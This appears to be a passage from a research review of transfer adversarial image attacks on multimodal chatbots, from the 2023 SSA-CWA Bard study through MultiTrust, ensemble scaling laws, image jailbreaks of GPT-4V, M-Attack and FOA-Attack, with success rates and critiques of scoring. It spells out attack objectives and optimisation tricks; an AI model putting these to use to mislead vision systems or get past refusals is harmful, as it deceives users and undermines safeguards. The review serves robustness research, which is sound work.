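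*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) asked ten volunteers with expertise in adversarial robustness to look at images altered by a different transfer attack, built on CLIP. At 16/255 they judged the changes invisible in 64.5% of the samples, and nearly all of them rated the pictures as normal. At 32/255 the changes were largely perceptible. Ordinary users would probably notice fewer changes, since they lack the volunteers' expertise and wouldn't be looking for alterations. The pattern of the noise also depends on the attack, so the 64.5% figure can't be assumed to hold for SSA-CWA.

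A chatbot that calls a castle two men has still failed if the noise is visible, since a person would recognize the castle. But visible noise weakens the claim that a victim would have no warning. Bing Chat's 30 rejections for noise are a small sign that the changes were not always well hidden, at least from software.

### One answer for each image

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing test results, two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. The intervals above already include this randomness, because each of the 100 outcomes reflects both the choice of photograph and chance in the answer. But they cannot separate the two, and the difference matters to an attacker.

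Bard's 22% could mean that 22 photographs misled it every time and 78 never did, or that every photograph had a 22% chance of misleading it on any given upload. In the first case, five attempts with each image would still succeed on only 22 of them. In the second, each image would have a 1 − 0.78⁵, or about 71%, chance of producing at least one wrong answer in five attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues found jailbreak studies that compared one method's success rate from a single attempt with another's from the best of several hundred, which unfairly favors the second method.

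The check with other prompts suggests that Bard was closer to the first case, since the images that had misled it once did so again. Dong and colleagues do not report whether they retried the 78 unsuccessful images. Some might have succeeded with another prompt, and counting them would have raised the rate.

Repeated answers would also have made the comparisons between products more precise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that when two models answer the same questions, averaging over repeated answers cuts the error of the comparison from about 4 percentage points to 1 or 2. A similar reduction might have been enough to separate Bard from Bing Chat, if a real difference existed. The omission is understandable, because every upload took time and the study already needed 100 for each product.

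### Why nobody can repeat the tests

Dong and colleagues released their code, 200 adversarial images, overall success rates and some screenshots. The published results do not list each product's answer to each image. With such a list, readers could have compared the products image by image and applied their own rule to the vague answers.

Chouldechova and colleagues note that problems like these are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the testers kept very detailed records. When Chouldechova's team doubted a comparison in an earlier jailbreak study, they had to run new experiments. They could because the models, two versions of Meta's Llama 2, were open and the same files still worked.

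The 2023 tests can no longer be repeated on the same versions of the four products. Dong and colleagues expected Bard to change and recorded that they had used the version updated on 13 July. Google later replaced the model behind Bard and renamed the product Gemini, and Microsoft turned Bing Chat into Copilot. The paper gives a test date for GPT-4V but not for ERNIE Bot, and no version number for either. Dong and colleagues also wrote that users could reach Bard "through API access", but other researchers had found no API that July, so it is unclear how the images were submitted.

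Anyone can still run the code on the open surrogates to make new images, and anyone can show the 200 released images to a current chatbot, as later researchers have done. These tests measure newer systems, so a low success rate might reflect a better encoder, a new filter or training on similar images. It would not show whether Bard's rate in September 2023 was closer to 15% or 31%.

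## November 2023 to the end of 2024: later ensemble attacks on the same products

By November 2023, about a month after Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4V, an outside group had tested it again with the released Attack-Bard images. *How Many Are in This Image?* (Tu, Cui and colleagues, 2023) compared these images with random noise, which the first study had not done, and with the group's own attack. Over the following year, other researchers built new images using four, six and twelve open encoders, and several of them tried to make the chatbot name a specific wrong object.

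### GPT-4V and the released images

Tu and colleagues' attack used a single surrogate, a large version of CLIP. It moved a photograph's embedding towards CLIP's embedding of a phrase unrelated to the picture or, in a mixed version, towards the embeddings of several such phrases at once. The perturbation budgets were 32/255 and 64/255, and almost all viewers would notice a change of the larger size.

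An answer counted as a miss if it did not contain the label that two annotators had given the photograph. The scoring was therefore untargeted, even though the attack aimed at chosen phrases. People read GPT-4V's answers and counted refusals separately.

| Images shown to GPT-4V | Label missing | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 4% | 8% |
| Attack-Bard images | 30% | 16% |
| Mixed-phrase attack, ε = 32/255 | 26% | 22% |
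| Mixed-phrase attack, ε = 64/255 | 30% | 48% |

These percentages are all even whole numbers, while those for the open models, which were tested on 200 images, often end in .5. That would fit a test of 50 images per row. If so, 30% is 15 images, with a 95% interval of 19–44%.

Tu and colleagues gave GPT-4V only photographs that four versions of LLaVA had described correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. An image that has already fooled other chatbots is more likely than average to fool another, so the 30% probably overstates how often the whole Attack-Bard set would have fooled GPT-4V.

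Even with that advantage, the rate is lower than the 45% that Dong and colleagues counted in October. Refusals may explain the difference. GPT-4V refused none of the images in October, when it tended to describe them vaguely, whereas here its misses and refusals add up to 46%. OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime, or one group may have counted as refusals some answers that the other would have counted as vague and wrong descriptions.

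GPT-4V missed the label on 4% of the images with random noise, probably two photographs, compared with 30% of the Attack-Bard images. Unless the noise was much weaker than the attack, graininess alone doesn't explain GPT-4V's errors, so the optimized pattern must have contributed.

Tu and colleagues describe their single-encoder attack as comparable to the ensemble attack or stronger. On the open models, it beat the Attack-Bard images by an average of 8.4 percentage points, but with four times the perturbation budget that Dong and colleagues had used. With twice their budget, it did 3.6 points worse than the Attack-Bard images. On GPT-4V, doubling the budget from 32/255 to 64/255 mostly produced more refusals.

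Results on the open models also suggest a possible reason why ERNIE Bot misread so many of the 2023 images. InternLM-X, an open chatbot, missed the label on 86.0% of the Attack-Bard images, the highest rate among the open models in this test. Its encoder is of the same type as BLIP-2's, which was one of Dong and colleagues' three surrogates. Random noise hardly affected InternLM-X, which missed 13.0% of noisy images and 16.5% of clean ones. So a model with an encoder close to a surrogate can have an error rate as high as ERNIE Bot's without being generally weak to noise, although this doesn't show that ERNIE Bot had such an encoder.

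At the other extreme, CogVLM missed 15.5% of the Attack-Bard images and 11.0% of the clean ones. Fuyu, which has no separate vision encoder and feeds images almost directly to its language model, missed 50.0%, up from 22.5%. Images optimized entirely on vision encoders can therefore mislead a model without one, which suggests that the shared weakness does not depend only on similar architecture.

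### Redrawing the photograph

Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*, dropped the limit on how much each colour value may change. They argued that attacks such as SSA and CWA leave noticeable noise, need many small steps and transfer poorly when the goal is to make the chatbot give a chosen answer. For comparison, they adapted several of these attacks into targeted versions, using four CLIP encoders, ε = 16/255 and 300 rounds. Each attack moved a photograph's embedding towards that of a picture generated from the target caption, as Zhao and colleagues had done in 2023.

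Their own method, AdvDiffVLM, uses a diffusion model to redraw the photograph. At each step of removing noise, the model follows the score, the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable as a natural image.

The attacker wants a picture that is natural and leads the chatbot to give the chosen caption. Bayes' theorem splits the score for that combined goal into the ordinary score, which the diffusion model provides, and terms for how strongly the picture implies the caption. An attacker cannot calculate those terms for a closed chatbot, so Guo and colleagues estimate them from the gradients of the surrogates. They also use GradCAM, a technique that shows which regions of a picture matter most to a model, to limit changes in those regions and spread them over the rest.

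Guo and colleagues report that the method is 5 to 10 times faster than the older attacks and transfers better, and that its images fooled commercial systems including GPT-4V. Their main comparison on open models uses the same kind of similarity score as Zhao and colleagues, rather than the share of images that succeeded.

These images are also hard to compare with those from 2023. A redrawn photograph may look cleaner than one covered in faint noise and still differ from the original by far more than 16 levels in many places. No budget guarantees that it is still the same picture, so viewers would have to judge. Diffusion purification may also work less well on such images, because a diffusion model has already made them look natural.

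### SSA-CWA again, with six surrogates

The closest thing to a replication of the 2023 tests came out in June 2024. *MultiTrust* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared 21 multimodal models on 32 tasks, two of which used SSA-CWA to attack image descriptions. Several of the researchers had worked on the Bard study, and Dong was one of the project's leaders, so the test was not independent. They used 100 random photographs from the same competition set, kept ε at 16/255 and, for the untargeted task, again aimed to push each embedding away from its starting point.

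They expanded the ensemble from three surrogates to six: one CLIP encoder from OpenAI, four from OpenCLIP (an open project that trains models of the same kind), and one from SigLIP (a relative of CLIP trained with a different loss). They cut the optimization from 500 rounds to 50. They also relabelled the photographs with everyday words, so that every breed of dog became "dog", and asked each target model for a detailed description.

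GPT-4, instead of a human reader, judged whether each description mentioned the labelled object and, separately, whether it complained of noise, poor quality or alteration. Zhang, Huang and colleagues treated such a complaint as a sign that the attack had failed. In the selected results below, the two upper limits follow from GPT-4V's rank as third best of the 21 models.

| Model | Main object mentioned | Noise or poor quality reported |
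|---|---|---|
| InternVL-Chat (open) | 48% | 0% |
| CogVLM (open) | 43% | 1% |
| GPT-4V | 31% | 29% |
| Gemini Pro | at most 31% | 5% |
| Claude 3 | at most 31% | 2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT (open) | 21% | 15% |

Most of the models named the object in more than 90% of the unaltered photographs but in fewer than 20% of the altered ones. The models did not include ERNIE Bot or Copilot.

GPT-4V failed to mention the object in 69 of the 100 images (95% interval 59–77%), compared with 45 wrong descriptions in October 2023. The higher number does not necessarily mean that GPT-4V had become easier to fool, because the two tests counted failures differently. In one example, GPT-4V described an altered panda as a dark, low-resolution picture with two glowing orbs. A human reader in 2023 might have been unsure whether that named a wrong object, while GPT-4 only had to notice that the word "panda" was missing.

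GPT-4V gave 40 wrong descriptions without any warning if all 29 reports of noise came with a missing object, and 69 if none did. The 2023 figure of 45 falls within that range, so GPT-4V may have become no more vulnerable, even though the attack used twice as many surrogates.

The change is clearer for Google's models. Gemini Pro, from the model family that replaced the one behind Bard, failed to mention the object in at least 69 of the images and reported noise in only 5, so it missed the object without warning the user in at least 64. Bard had done better than GPT-4V in 2023, but on these images Gemini Pro did no better than GPT-4V and warned the user much less often. Both Google's model and the surrogates had changed, so one cannot say which change mattered more. Zhang, Huang and colleagues also tested a model rather than Google's consumer chatbot, and the two may not have had the same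 filters.

GPT-4's scores reportedly correlated at 0.91 with people's on a sample of answers. That check used graded answers about pictures from sensors such as infrared cameras, so it provides little evidence of how well GPT-4 judged vague descriptions of photographs. One advantage of an automatic judge here is that it applies the same question to every model.

InternVL-Chat and CogVLM did best, and Zhang, Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because their vision encoders differ most from the surrogates. Tu and colleagues had also found CogVLM unusually robust but credited its size. The two tests together favour the explanation based on the surrogates. CogVLM missed the label on 15.5% of the Attack-Bard images, made with three encoders, and on 57% of the images made with six. Its size was the same in both tests, and the six-encoder images were made at the same budget with a tenth of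 the optimization rounds. The studies used different prompts and scoring, but a gap this wide is unlikely to come from scoring alone.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues warn that an unusual encoder may stop protecting a model once attackers add it to their ensemble. A company that keeps its encoder secret is better protected against this than the makers of CogVLM, whose encoder anyone can download.

### Naming a chosen object

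The second attack in MultiTrust was targeted. For each photograph, Zhang, Huang and colleagues drew a false label at random from their list of everyday words and looked for the altered image x that minimizes

Σᵢ D(fᵢ(x), gᵢ(y′)), with no colour value more than 16 away from the original.

Here y′ is the false label, fᵢ and gᵢ are the vision and text encoders of surrogate i, and D is a distance between embeddings. The attack succeeded if the description mentioned the false object.

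Claude 3 mentioned the false object in 26% of cases and GPT-4V in 27% (95% interval 19–36%). These were the two lowest rates, so Gemini Pro's was at least 27%. More than half of the models mentioned the object more than half the time, including Qwen-VL-Plus, a commercial model from Alibaba. Dong and colleagues' text description attack, which also aimed at a false sentence, had made Bard name a wrong object in only 10% of cases, even though any wrong object counted.

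In 2023, Zhao and colleagues found that images optimized to match text directly transferred badly, probably because they overfitted to the surrogate. The better results here suggest that using six surrogates reduced that overfitting, but no one tested this by attacking the same chatbots with the same target labels using one encoder and then six.

GPT-4V's answers mentioned poor image quality for 64% of the targeted images, compared with 29% of the untargeted ones. Zhang, Huang and colleagues explain that putting a parrot into a picture of a butterfly takes more semantic changes, which make the picture look noisier. For targeted images, such remarks were more than twice as common as answers naming the chosen object, and would often have warned a user who read them.

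A model can mention the false object and still describe the true one. In one published answer to a targeted image, GPT-4V described a banner resembling a menu with a castle-like building behind it, and noted the low resolution. mPLUG-Owl, an open model, described only a menu on a table. An attack on GPT-4V that adds an object to a correct description is less harmful than one that replaces the subject, but both score the same when only mentions are counted.

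### What twelve surrogates added

If six encoders do more than three, the obvious next step is to keep adding them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, did so in November 2024, again with Dong and other members of the Bard team taking part. They began with image classifiers. With ensembles of 1 to 64 surrogates and SSA-CWA at ε = 8/255, they tried to make unseen classifiers label 100 photographs from the competition set as a chosen object, such as a cat or a ship. The success rate on unseen classifiers followed the pattern

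success rate = α log T + C,

where T is the number of surrogates and α and C are constants fitted to the results. Under this law, each doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of percentage points. If one surrogate gave 20% and two gave 30%, four would give 40% and eight 50%, and the next ten points would require eight more surrogates. The law has to fail as the rate approaches 100%, as Liu and colleagues note.

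Adding surrogates helps only if the optimization can use them all. When Liu and colleagues averaged the gradients of up to 30 classifiers in an ordinary momentum attack, the gradients increasingly cancelled one another and the total shrank towards zero. With CWA, which favours directions on which the surrogates agree, the total grew as the ensemble did. This supports CWA better than the small rise in gradient agreement that Chen, Zhang and colleagues had measured in 2023.

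Liu and colleagues' theory for the law is much weaker than their experiments. They prove that, if the surrogates and the target are drawn independently from the same pool of models, the finished image's loss on unseen models exceeds the best possible loss by an average that approaches D/(2T), where D is the number of colour values and T the number of surrogates. A 224 by 224 image has 150,528 colour values, so 64 surrogates would leave an excess of about 1,176, whereas a classifier guessing at random among 1,000 labels has a loss of about 6.9. The formula is informative only for ensembles far larger than anyone could assemble, and Liu and colleagues accept that their theorems are not directly related to the measured rates.

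The attack on the commercial models kept the same five chosen objects but used 12 CLIP encoders from OpenCLIP as surrogates. It now pulled each photograph's embedding towards that of a picture of the chosen object, instead of aiming at a classifier's label. At ε = 8/255, success rates on the commercial models rose with the number of encoders, as they had on the classifiers. GPT-4 judged the answers by two rules. The stricter rule, which followed MultiTrust, did not count a success if the model's answer indicated that the picture was badly distorted. The looser rule required only that the description mention the chosen object. The results below use the looser rule and all 12 encoders.

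| Chosen object | GPT-4o, ε = 8/255 | GPT-4o, ε = 16/255 | GPT-4 Turbo, ε = 16/255 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 58% | 99% | 99% | 91% |
| Bird | 56% | 97% | 97% | 80% |
| Ship | 57% | 91% | 92% | 79% |
| Deer | 40% | 89% | 86% | 74% |
| Car | 22% | 52% | 55% | 42% |
| Average | 47% | 86% | 86% | 73% |

Liu and colleagues summarize the success rates as over 90% on the GPT models and over 60% on the other commercial ones. The rate on the GPT models exceeds 90% for three of the five objects but averages 86%, and the car falls well short of both figures. These rates are still far higher than any reported on OpenAI's models with the 2023 images, and the goal was harder. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o came after the GPT-4V that Dong and colleagues tested, so newer versions had not fixed the weakness.

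Several differences besides the increase from six surrogates to twelve could explain the jump from 27% in MultiTrust to 86% here. MultiTrust used random labels, while Liu and colleagues used five common objects. MultiTrust also matched the picture to a word instead of to another picture, and tested an earlier model. The scoring may matter as much. In MultiTrust, GPT-4V's answers included complaints about 64% of the targeted images, and the looser rule ignores complaints. Under the stricter rule at 8/255, Liu and colleagues report success rates above 30% for most objects. Their evidence that extra surrogates help comes from tests in which they varied only the number of surrogates.

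The looser rule may also count accurate descriptions as mistakes. Liu and colleagues show that the perturbation begins to resemble the chosen object as the ensemble grows, so that a cat gradually appears in the pattern added to the photograph. They add that the attack turns into image generation if the perturbation is allowed to be large enough. A chatbot that mentions a faint cat in such a picture may be describing something that is there. Asking people what they saw in the images at 16/255 would have separated these cases from real mistakes.

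Larger ensembles of surrogates brought no gain against adversarially trained classifiers. Liu and colleagues conclude that the law holds only when target and surrogates come from the same broad family. That fits the high rates on GPT-4o if its image component resembles the CLIP models used to attack it, but OpenAI has not published enough about GPT-4o to check this directly.

### Wrong descriptions and forbidden answers

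All of these attacks made chatbots misread images. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*, instead tested whether altered images could make GPT-4V break its rules. They collected 1,445 harmful questions covering 11 safety policies. They then optimized images on one surrogate, the 7-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4, using two published methods. VisualAdv makes harmful text more probable, and ImageHijacks makes the model more likely to begin by agreeing to the request. Llama Guard, Meta's language model for recognizing harmful text, classified the answers.

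| Model | Harmful answers without attack | With VisualAdv image | With ImageHijacks image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (surrogate) | 9.68% | 34.08% | 36.74% |
| CogVLM | 6.95% | 9.68% | 8.38% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.39% | 2.45% | 2.86% |
| Fuyu | 8.66% | 6.75% | 6.27% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 17.93% | 15.75% | 17.11% |
| GPT-4V | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The images worked on the model used to make them and almost nowhere else. On Fuyu and LLaVA-1.5, they produced fewer harmful answers than the questions did without an attack. They never succeeded on GPT-4V in 1,445 questions, so their true success rate there is probably below 0.3%. However, each method seems to have used a single image for all the questions, so the test covers very few images.

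Chen, Han and colleagues point out that the images leave the harmful question unchanged, so GPT-4V can recognize it from the words and refuse. In the misdescription tests, by contrast, the request to describe a photograph is harmless, and the chatbot has no reason to refuse it unless it notices something wrong with the picture. A jailbreak image therefore has to overcome the chatbot's training to refuse as well as disturb what it sees.

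The contrast is not entirely fair, because the jailbreak images were made on one surrogate, and images made on single encoders had misled Bard on at most 1 of 20 photographs in 2023. Text attacks in the jailbreak study give a small sign that an ensemble might have helped. GPT-4 gave harmful answers in 0.68% of cases without an added string of characters, in at most 1.91% with a string optimized on one open language model, and in 2.39% with a string optimized on two.

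Tu and colleagues had found the same gap between the two goals in 2023. Jailbreak images made on three open models, one at a time, roughly doubled the rate of toxic answers from the model each was made on, but raised it by only about 5% across all the models. Later in 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues studied more than 40 open models and found that image jailbreaks hardly transferred to other models, even when they were optimized on an ensemble.

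## The 2023 images and method tested again on newer models

Dong and colleagues released 200 altered images and the code for making them. Later researchers can show a newer model the old images to check whether it shares the weakness that misled GPT-4V in October 2023, or use the code to make new images and check whether the method still works. The results can differ, because a company could train its model on the released images until none of them worked, and new ones might still mislead it.

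### The released images on o1

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (January 2025), Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model becomes harder to fool when it reasons for longer. They showed the released images to o1-v, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 that accepts pictures. o1 works through intermediate steps in text before it answers. The researchers gave o1-v class labels in the prompt, asked it to pick the right one for each picture, and counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker.

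Zaremba and colleagues published the results as curves. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, put the attack's success rate on o1-v at 46%, falling to 39% with the largest amount of reasoning shown, a difference of 14 images out of 200. Zaremba and colleagues report that longer reasoning consistently improved accuracy on the altered images. It also improved accuracy on the unaltered versions, so some of the seven-point drop probably came from o1-v getting better at labelling pictures in general.

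### Why 46% and 45% are not comparable

The 46% on o1-v is almost the same as the 45% that Dong and colleagues counted on GPT-4V fifteen months earlier, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. GPT-4V described each picture in its own words, and an answer counted as wrong only if it misidentified the main object, whereas o1-v had to choose the exact label.

McDonald and colleagues had three open models describe an altered picture of an American coot, a black waterbird, then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to choose a label using only the description. One open model described a black duck swimming, and Claude chose "drake". That is an error if the label has to be exact, but a reader in 2023 might well have accepted "a black duck" as naming the main object.

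Models also make mistakes without any attack when asked for exact labels. In McDonald and colleagues' labelling test, the five open models mislabelled between 18% and 43% of the unaltered photographs, while GPT-4V had described all of its unaltered photographs correctly in 2023. Some of o1-v's 46% must therefore be ordinary mistakes. If o1-v mislabelled 15% of the unaltered photographs, the attack might account for as few as 31 of the 46 points. Its accuracy was far lower on the altered images than on the unaltered ones, so the attack still caused many of the errors.

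Other differences would have made the test easier for o1-v. A model given a list of labels can guess from it, whereas GPT-4V tended to answer vaguely when an image confused it. Zaremba and colleagues also used special prompts to focus the model on robustness, which they did nowhere else in their study. Because some differences would have made the test easier and others harder, no simple correction would make the two rates comparable.

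The test images also differed, since the 2023 rates came from only 100 images. One of the prompts that McDonald and colleagues used lists 163 labels for the released set, but one of them, "category", looks like a stray column heading from a spreadsheet. The other 162 classes need at least 162 different photographs, so at least 62 of the released images show photographs that were not in the 2023 test.

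### Images that were never optimized on Bard

Dong and colleagues optimized the images on open models and showed Bard only the finished results. Zaremba and colleagues wrongly describe the pictures as "optimized against Bard", and McDonald and colleagues repeat this in their background section. Later in their paper, McDonald and colleagues correctly say that the images came from attacks on an ensemble of surrogate models, but add that the attacks were optimized for transfer to Bard and GPT-4V. Dong and colleagues did not tune anything for GPT-4V.

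The mistake changes what the o1-v result means. The images were built on open encoders, so their success on o1-v suggests that it shares a weakness with those encoders. If they had been tuned to Bard, their success would instead suggest a weakness shared by a Google product and an OpenAI model. The 2023 results also fit badly with tuning to Bard, because the images succeeded less often on Bard than on the other three products.

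### The same images on open models

McDonald and colleagues tested the 200 images on five open models, with and without a request to reason before answering. LLaVA-v1.5 uses an ordinary CLIP encoder. FARE-LLaVA has the same design, but its encoder had further training on adversarial images, with a budget of 2/255. Delta2-LLaVA had adversarial training from the start, in both the encoder and the chatbot, with a budget of 8/255. These three models chose among 30 labels. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and Qwen-2.5-VL-72B are much larger, so McDonald's team gave them all 1,000 ImageNet labels to bring their scores on unaltered pictures close to those of the smaller models. The figures below are percentages of pictures labelled correctly.

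| Model | Unaltered, direct answer | Altered, direct answer | Unaltered, with reasoning | Altered, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 69.5 | 38.0 | 82.0 | 44.5 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5 | 56.0 | 71.0 | 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0 | 62.0 | 72.5 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5 | 27.0 | 68.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0 | 13.0 | 67.5 | 18.0 |

The 2023 images still worked well on newer models. With reasoning, Qwen's accuracy fell by 49.5 points and Llama's by 41, despite their size. Under the rule used for o1-v, the attack's success rate on LLaVA-v1.5 would be 55.5%, although that model also mislabelled 18% of the unaltered photographs.

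Adversarial training nearly removed the effect. FARE-LLaVA lost 5.5 points and Delta2-LLaVA lost none. Delta2-LLaVA also withstood an attack at a budget of 16/255 in which McDonald and colleagues used each model's own gradients, which suggests that its robustness was not only due to its encoder being unlike the 2023 surrogates. They tried to make each model give a false colour, shape or texture for an object. LLaVA-v1.5 gave the false answer after about 6 steps on average and FARE-LLaVA after about 19, while Delta2-LLaVA never did within 100 steps. At 64/255, Delta2-LLaVA gave the false answer after about 25 steps.

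The protection lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures. If p is the share of adversarial images among all uploads, overall accuracy is 82.0 − 37.5p percent for LLaVA-v1.5 with reasoning and 72.5 + 0.5p percent for Delta2-LLaVA. Delta2-LLaVA does better only if more than a quarter of the uploads are adversarial. McDonald and colleagues accept this trade-off and suggest adversarial training mainly for models used in security.

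### Why longer reasoning helps so little

McDonald and colleagues argue that reasoning can protect a model only if the model already encodes the altered image reasonably well. The model reasons in text after the encoder has processed the image, so if the encoder has represented a waterbird as something like a swimming person, further reasoning will not correct the error.

In the test with written descriptions, more reasoning did not help Claude when the descriptions came from LLaVA-v1.5, but it did help when they came from the adversarially trained models, which fits the argument. Claude never saw the pictures, so the test did not measure its own resistance to altered images. Recovery is also harder in this setup than it would be inside a single model, because a sentence carries far less information than an embedding.

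A more direct test used InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, an open reasoning model, with and without further adversarial training of its encoder. McDonald and colleagues forced it to reason for a set number of tokens before choosing a label, and repeated each evaluation 30 times because 200 images give noisy results. Thousands of reasoning tokens brought a clear gain only with the retrained encoder. For a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning, while the original mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent, and gave the wrong answer.

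The gain from reasoning also depended on how the encoder had been retrained. With a training budget of 4/255, the model did better on altered pictures from the start but gained little from reasoning, and it did worse on unaltered pictures. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already provided most of the gain that reasoning could have.

The evidence from the five open models is less clear. Using a significance level of 0.01, McDonald and colleagues treat the gain from reasoning on altered pictures as real for the two adversarially trained LLaVA models and unproven for the other three. LLaVA-v1.5's gain of 6.5 points (p = 0.042) misses that threshold and FARE-LLaVA's gain of 9.5 (p = 0.0046) meets it, but the two gains differ by only 3 points, or six pictures. The difference between Llama's gain of half a point and Delta2-LLaVA's gain of 11 is much more convincing. o1-v's gain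 of 7 points is close to LLaVA-v1.5's, as one would expect if o1-v's encoder had no special protection.

### SSA-CWA as a weak baseline

Several groups in 2025 used SSA-CWA, the 2023 study's ensemble method, as a baseline for their own attacks, which tried to make chatbots describe a picture chosen by the attacker instead of the one shown. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced M-Attack in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) built FOA-Attack on M-Attack in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*.

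Both groups altered photographs from the competition set that Dong and colleagues had used, at the same budget of 16/255, and paired each photograph with an unrelated target picture. The chatbot described the altered photograph and the target picture, and a GPT model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues counted scores above 0.3 as successes, while Jia and colleagues used 0.5 as their main threshold. In the GPT model's instructions, 0.3 to 0.5 means the same general theme with different descriptions, and 0.5 to 0.7 means the same subject with some details missing. An answer could therefore pass the lower threshold without naming the target's subject.

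Jia and colleagues tested 1,000 photographs and reported both thresholds. These are their success rates in percent.

| Model | SSA-CWA, above 0.3 | SSA-CWA, above 0.5 | M-Attack, above 0.3 | M-Attack, above 0.5 | FOA-Attack, above 0.3 | FOA-Attack, above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 0.5 | 86.8 | 60.3 | 94.8 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 89.1 | 60.8 | 95.6 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 75.5 | 44.8 | 86.7 | 53.4 |
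| Claude 3.5 | 3.2 | 0.4 | 17.9 | 6.0 | 28.4 | 11.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 23.8 | 8.9 | 36.4 | 15.8 |

Li and colleagues tested SSA-CWA on a smaller set of 100 photographs. The share scoring above 0.3 for similarity to the target was 9% on GPT-4o, 4% on Gemini 2.0 and 5% on Claude 3.5. Neither table includes unaltered photographs, which would occasionally resemble the target by chance, so the effect of SSA-CWA may be even smaller than the scores.

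### Why a score near zero does not contradict 45%

The 2023 attack was untargeted, so describing a photograph of a castle as two men counted as a success. In the targeted tests of 2025, the same answer would fail if the target picture showed a child eating cake. Suppose an attack makes a chatbot name a wrong subject for 45% of photographs, and each of 200 wrong subjects is equally likely. The chatbot would then name the chosen subject for about 0.2% of photographs, which is close to SSA-CWA's score on the 1,000 photographs.

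The 2025 success rates also don't measure how often SSA-CWA kept the chatbots from describing the original picture correctly. Li and colleagues report that, among the SSA-CWA images that failed to produce the target, 21% got a vague description from GPT-4o, 29% from Claude 3.5 and 75% from Gemini 2.0. Their text summarizes such answers as about 20% of responses, which fits GPT-4o but not Gemini. If the 75% refers to the same 100 photographs, Gemini gave vague answers to about 72 of them. Some of those would probably have counted as errors in 2023.

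### How good a baseline is it?

SSA-CWA's very low scores also depend on how the two groups ran it. Li and colleagues used the surrogate models from each method's own paper. For SSA-CWA in 2023, these were three encoders, only one of them CLIP itself, while M-Attack used three versions of CLIP. In 2024, the MultiTrust team ran SSA-CWA with six encoders and made GPT-4V mention a chosen object in 27% of descriptions. Their test was looser in one respect, because a passing mention counted as success, but the result suggests that a better choice of surrogates would have raised SSA-CWA's scores.

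Results for another baseline in the same papers are a stronger reason for caution. Both groups tested Zhao and colleagues' method, which matches the embeddings of two pictures, on GPT-4o. They used the same large CLIP encoder and counted a score above 0.3 as a success, but Li and colleagues reported a success rate of 2% and Jia and colleagues reported 69.9%. The gap is too wide to be chance, so the two groups must have used different settings or run the method differently.

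In the paper by Jia and colleagues, this single-encoder attack also beat SSA-CWA on GPT-4o, by 39.7% to 0.5% at the stricter threshold. Since SSA-CWA is an ensemble method and did so much worse than plain matching with one encoder, it was probably a poor fit for the task as they ran it. The scores are good evidence that the 2023 recipe rarely produces a chosen description when used as a ready-made baseline, but weak evidence about what its optimizer could do with newer surrogates.

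### Cropping the picture at every step

M-Attack changes very little in the usual procedure. At each of 300 steps, it crops the altered photograph at random, keeping between half and all of its area, and enlarges the crop to full size. It then changes the pixels to increase

(1/m) Σⱼ cos( fⱼ(crop of x), fⱼ(t) ), with no colour value more than 16 away from the original,

where x is the altered photograph, t is the target picture (which M-Attack also crops), fⱼ is one of the m surrogate encoders, and cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings.

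Li and colleagues introduced the cropping after studying failed attacks, in which the changes were spread almost evenly over the picture and had no recognizable shapes. Cropping forces each part of the photograph to resemble the target on its own. Two crops that each cover more than half of the picture must overlap, usually near the centre, so the optimization changes that area repeatedly and builds up detail there.

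Without cropping, the altered photograph matched the target most closely on the surrogates but succeeded least often on the chatbots. This looks like the overfitting that Zhao and colleagues suspected in 2023.

M-Attack also changed the pictures less. SSA-CWA changed colour values by an average of about 15 levels out of the 16 allowed, and M-Attack by about 8. With a limit of 8 levels, M-Attack still succeeded on 82% of photographs against GPT-4o, but only 5% against Claude 3.5. With a limit of 4, its success rate against GPT-4o fell to 26%.

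### What FOA-Attack adds

A vision transformer produces an embedding for the whole picture and one for each small patch of it. M-Attack uses only the embedding of the whole picture (or crop). FOA-Attack also groups the patch embeddings of each picture into a few clusters, pairs the clusters of the altered photograph with those of the target so that the total difference is as small as possible, and adjusts the photograph to reduce that difference. Finding the best pairing is an optimal transport problem, named after the task of moving goods at the lowest cost.

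FOA-Attack also adjusts how much each surrogate counts. It divides each surrogate's current loss by its loss one step earlier, giving a ratio Sᵢ, and sets the weight to

Wᵢ = m · exp(Sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ).

A surrogate whose loss is falling quickly has a low ratio and so gets a lower weight, which keeps the easiest surrogate from dominating. In practice the weights barely change. Two surrogates with ratios of 0.90 and 0.99 get weights of about 0.96 and 1.04. Removing this step lowered success on GPT-4o from 81 to 79 photographs out of 100.

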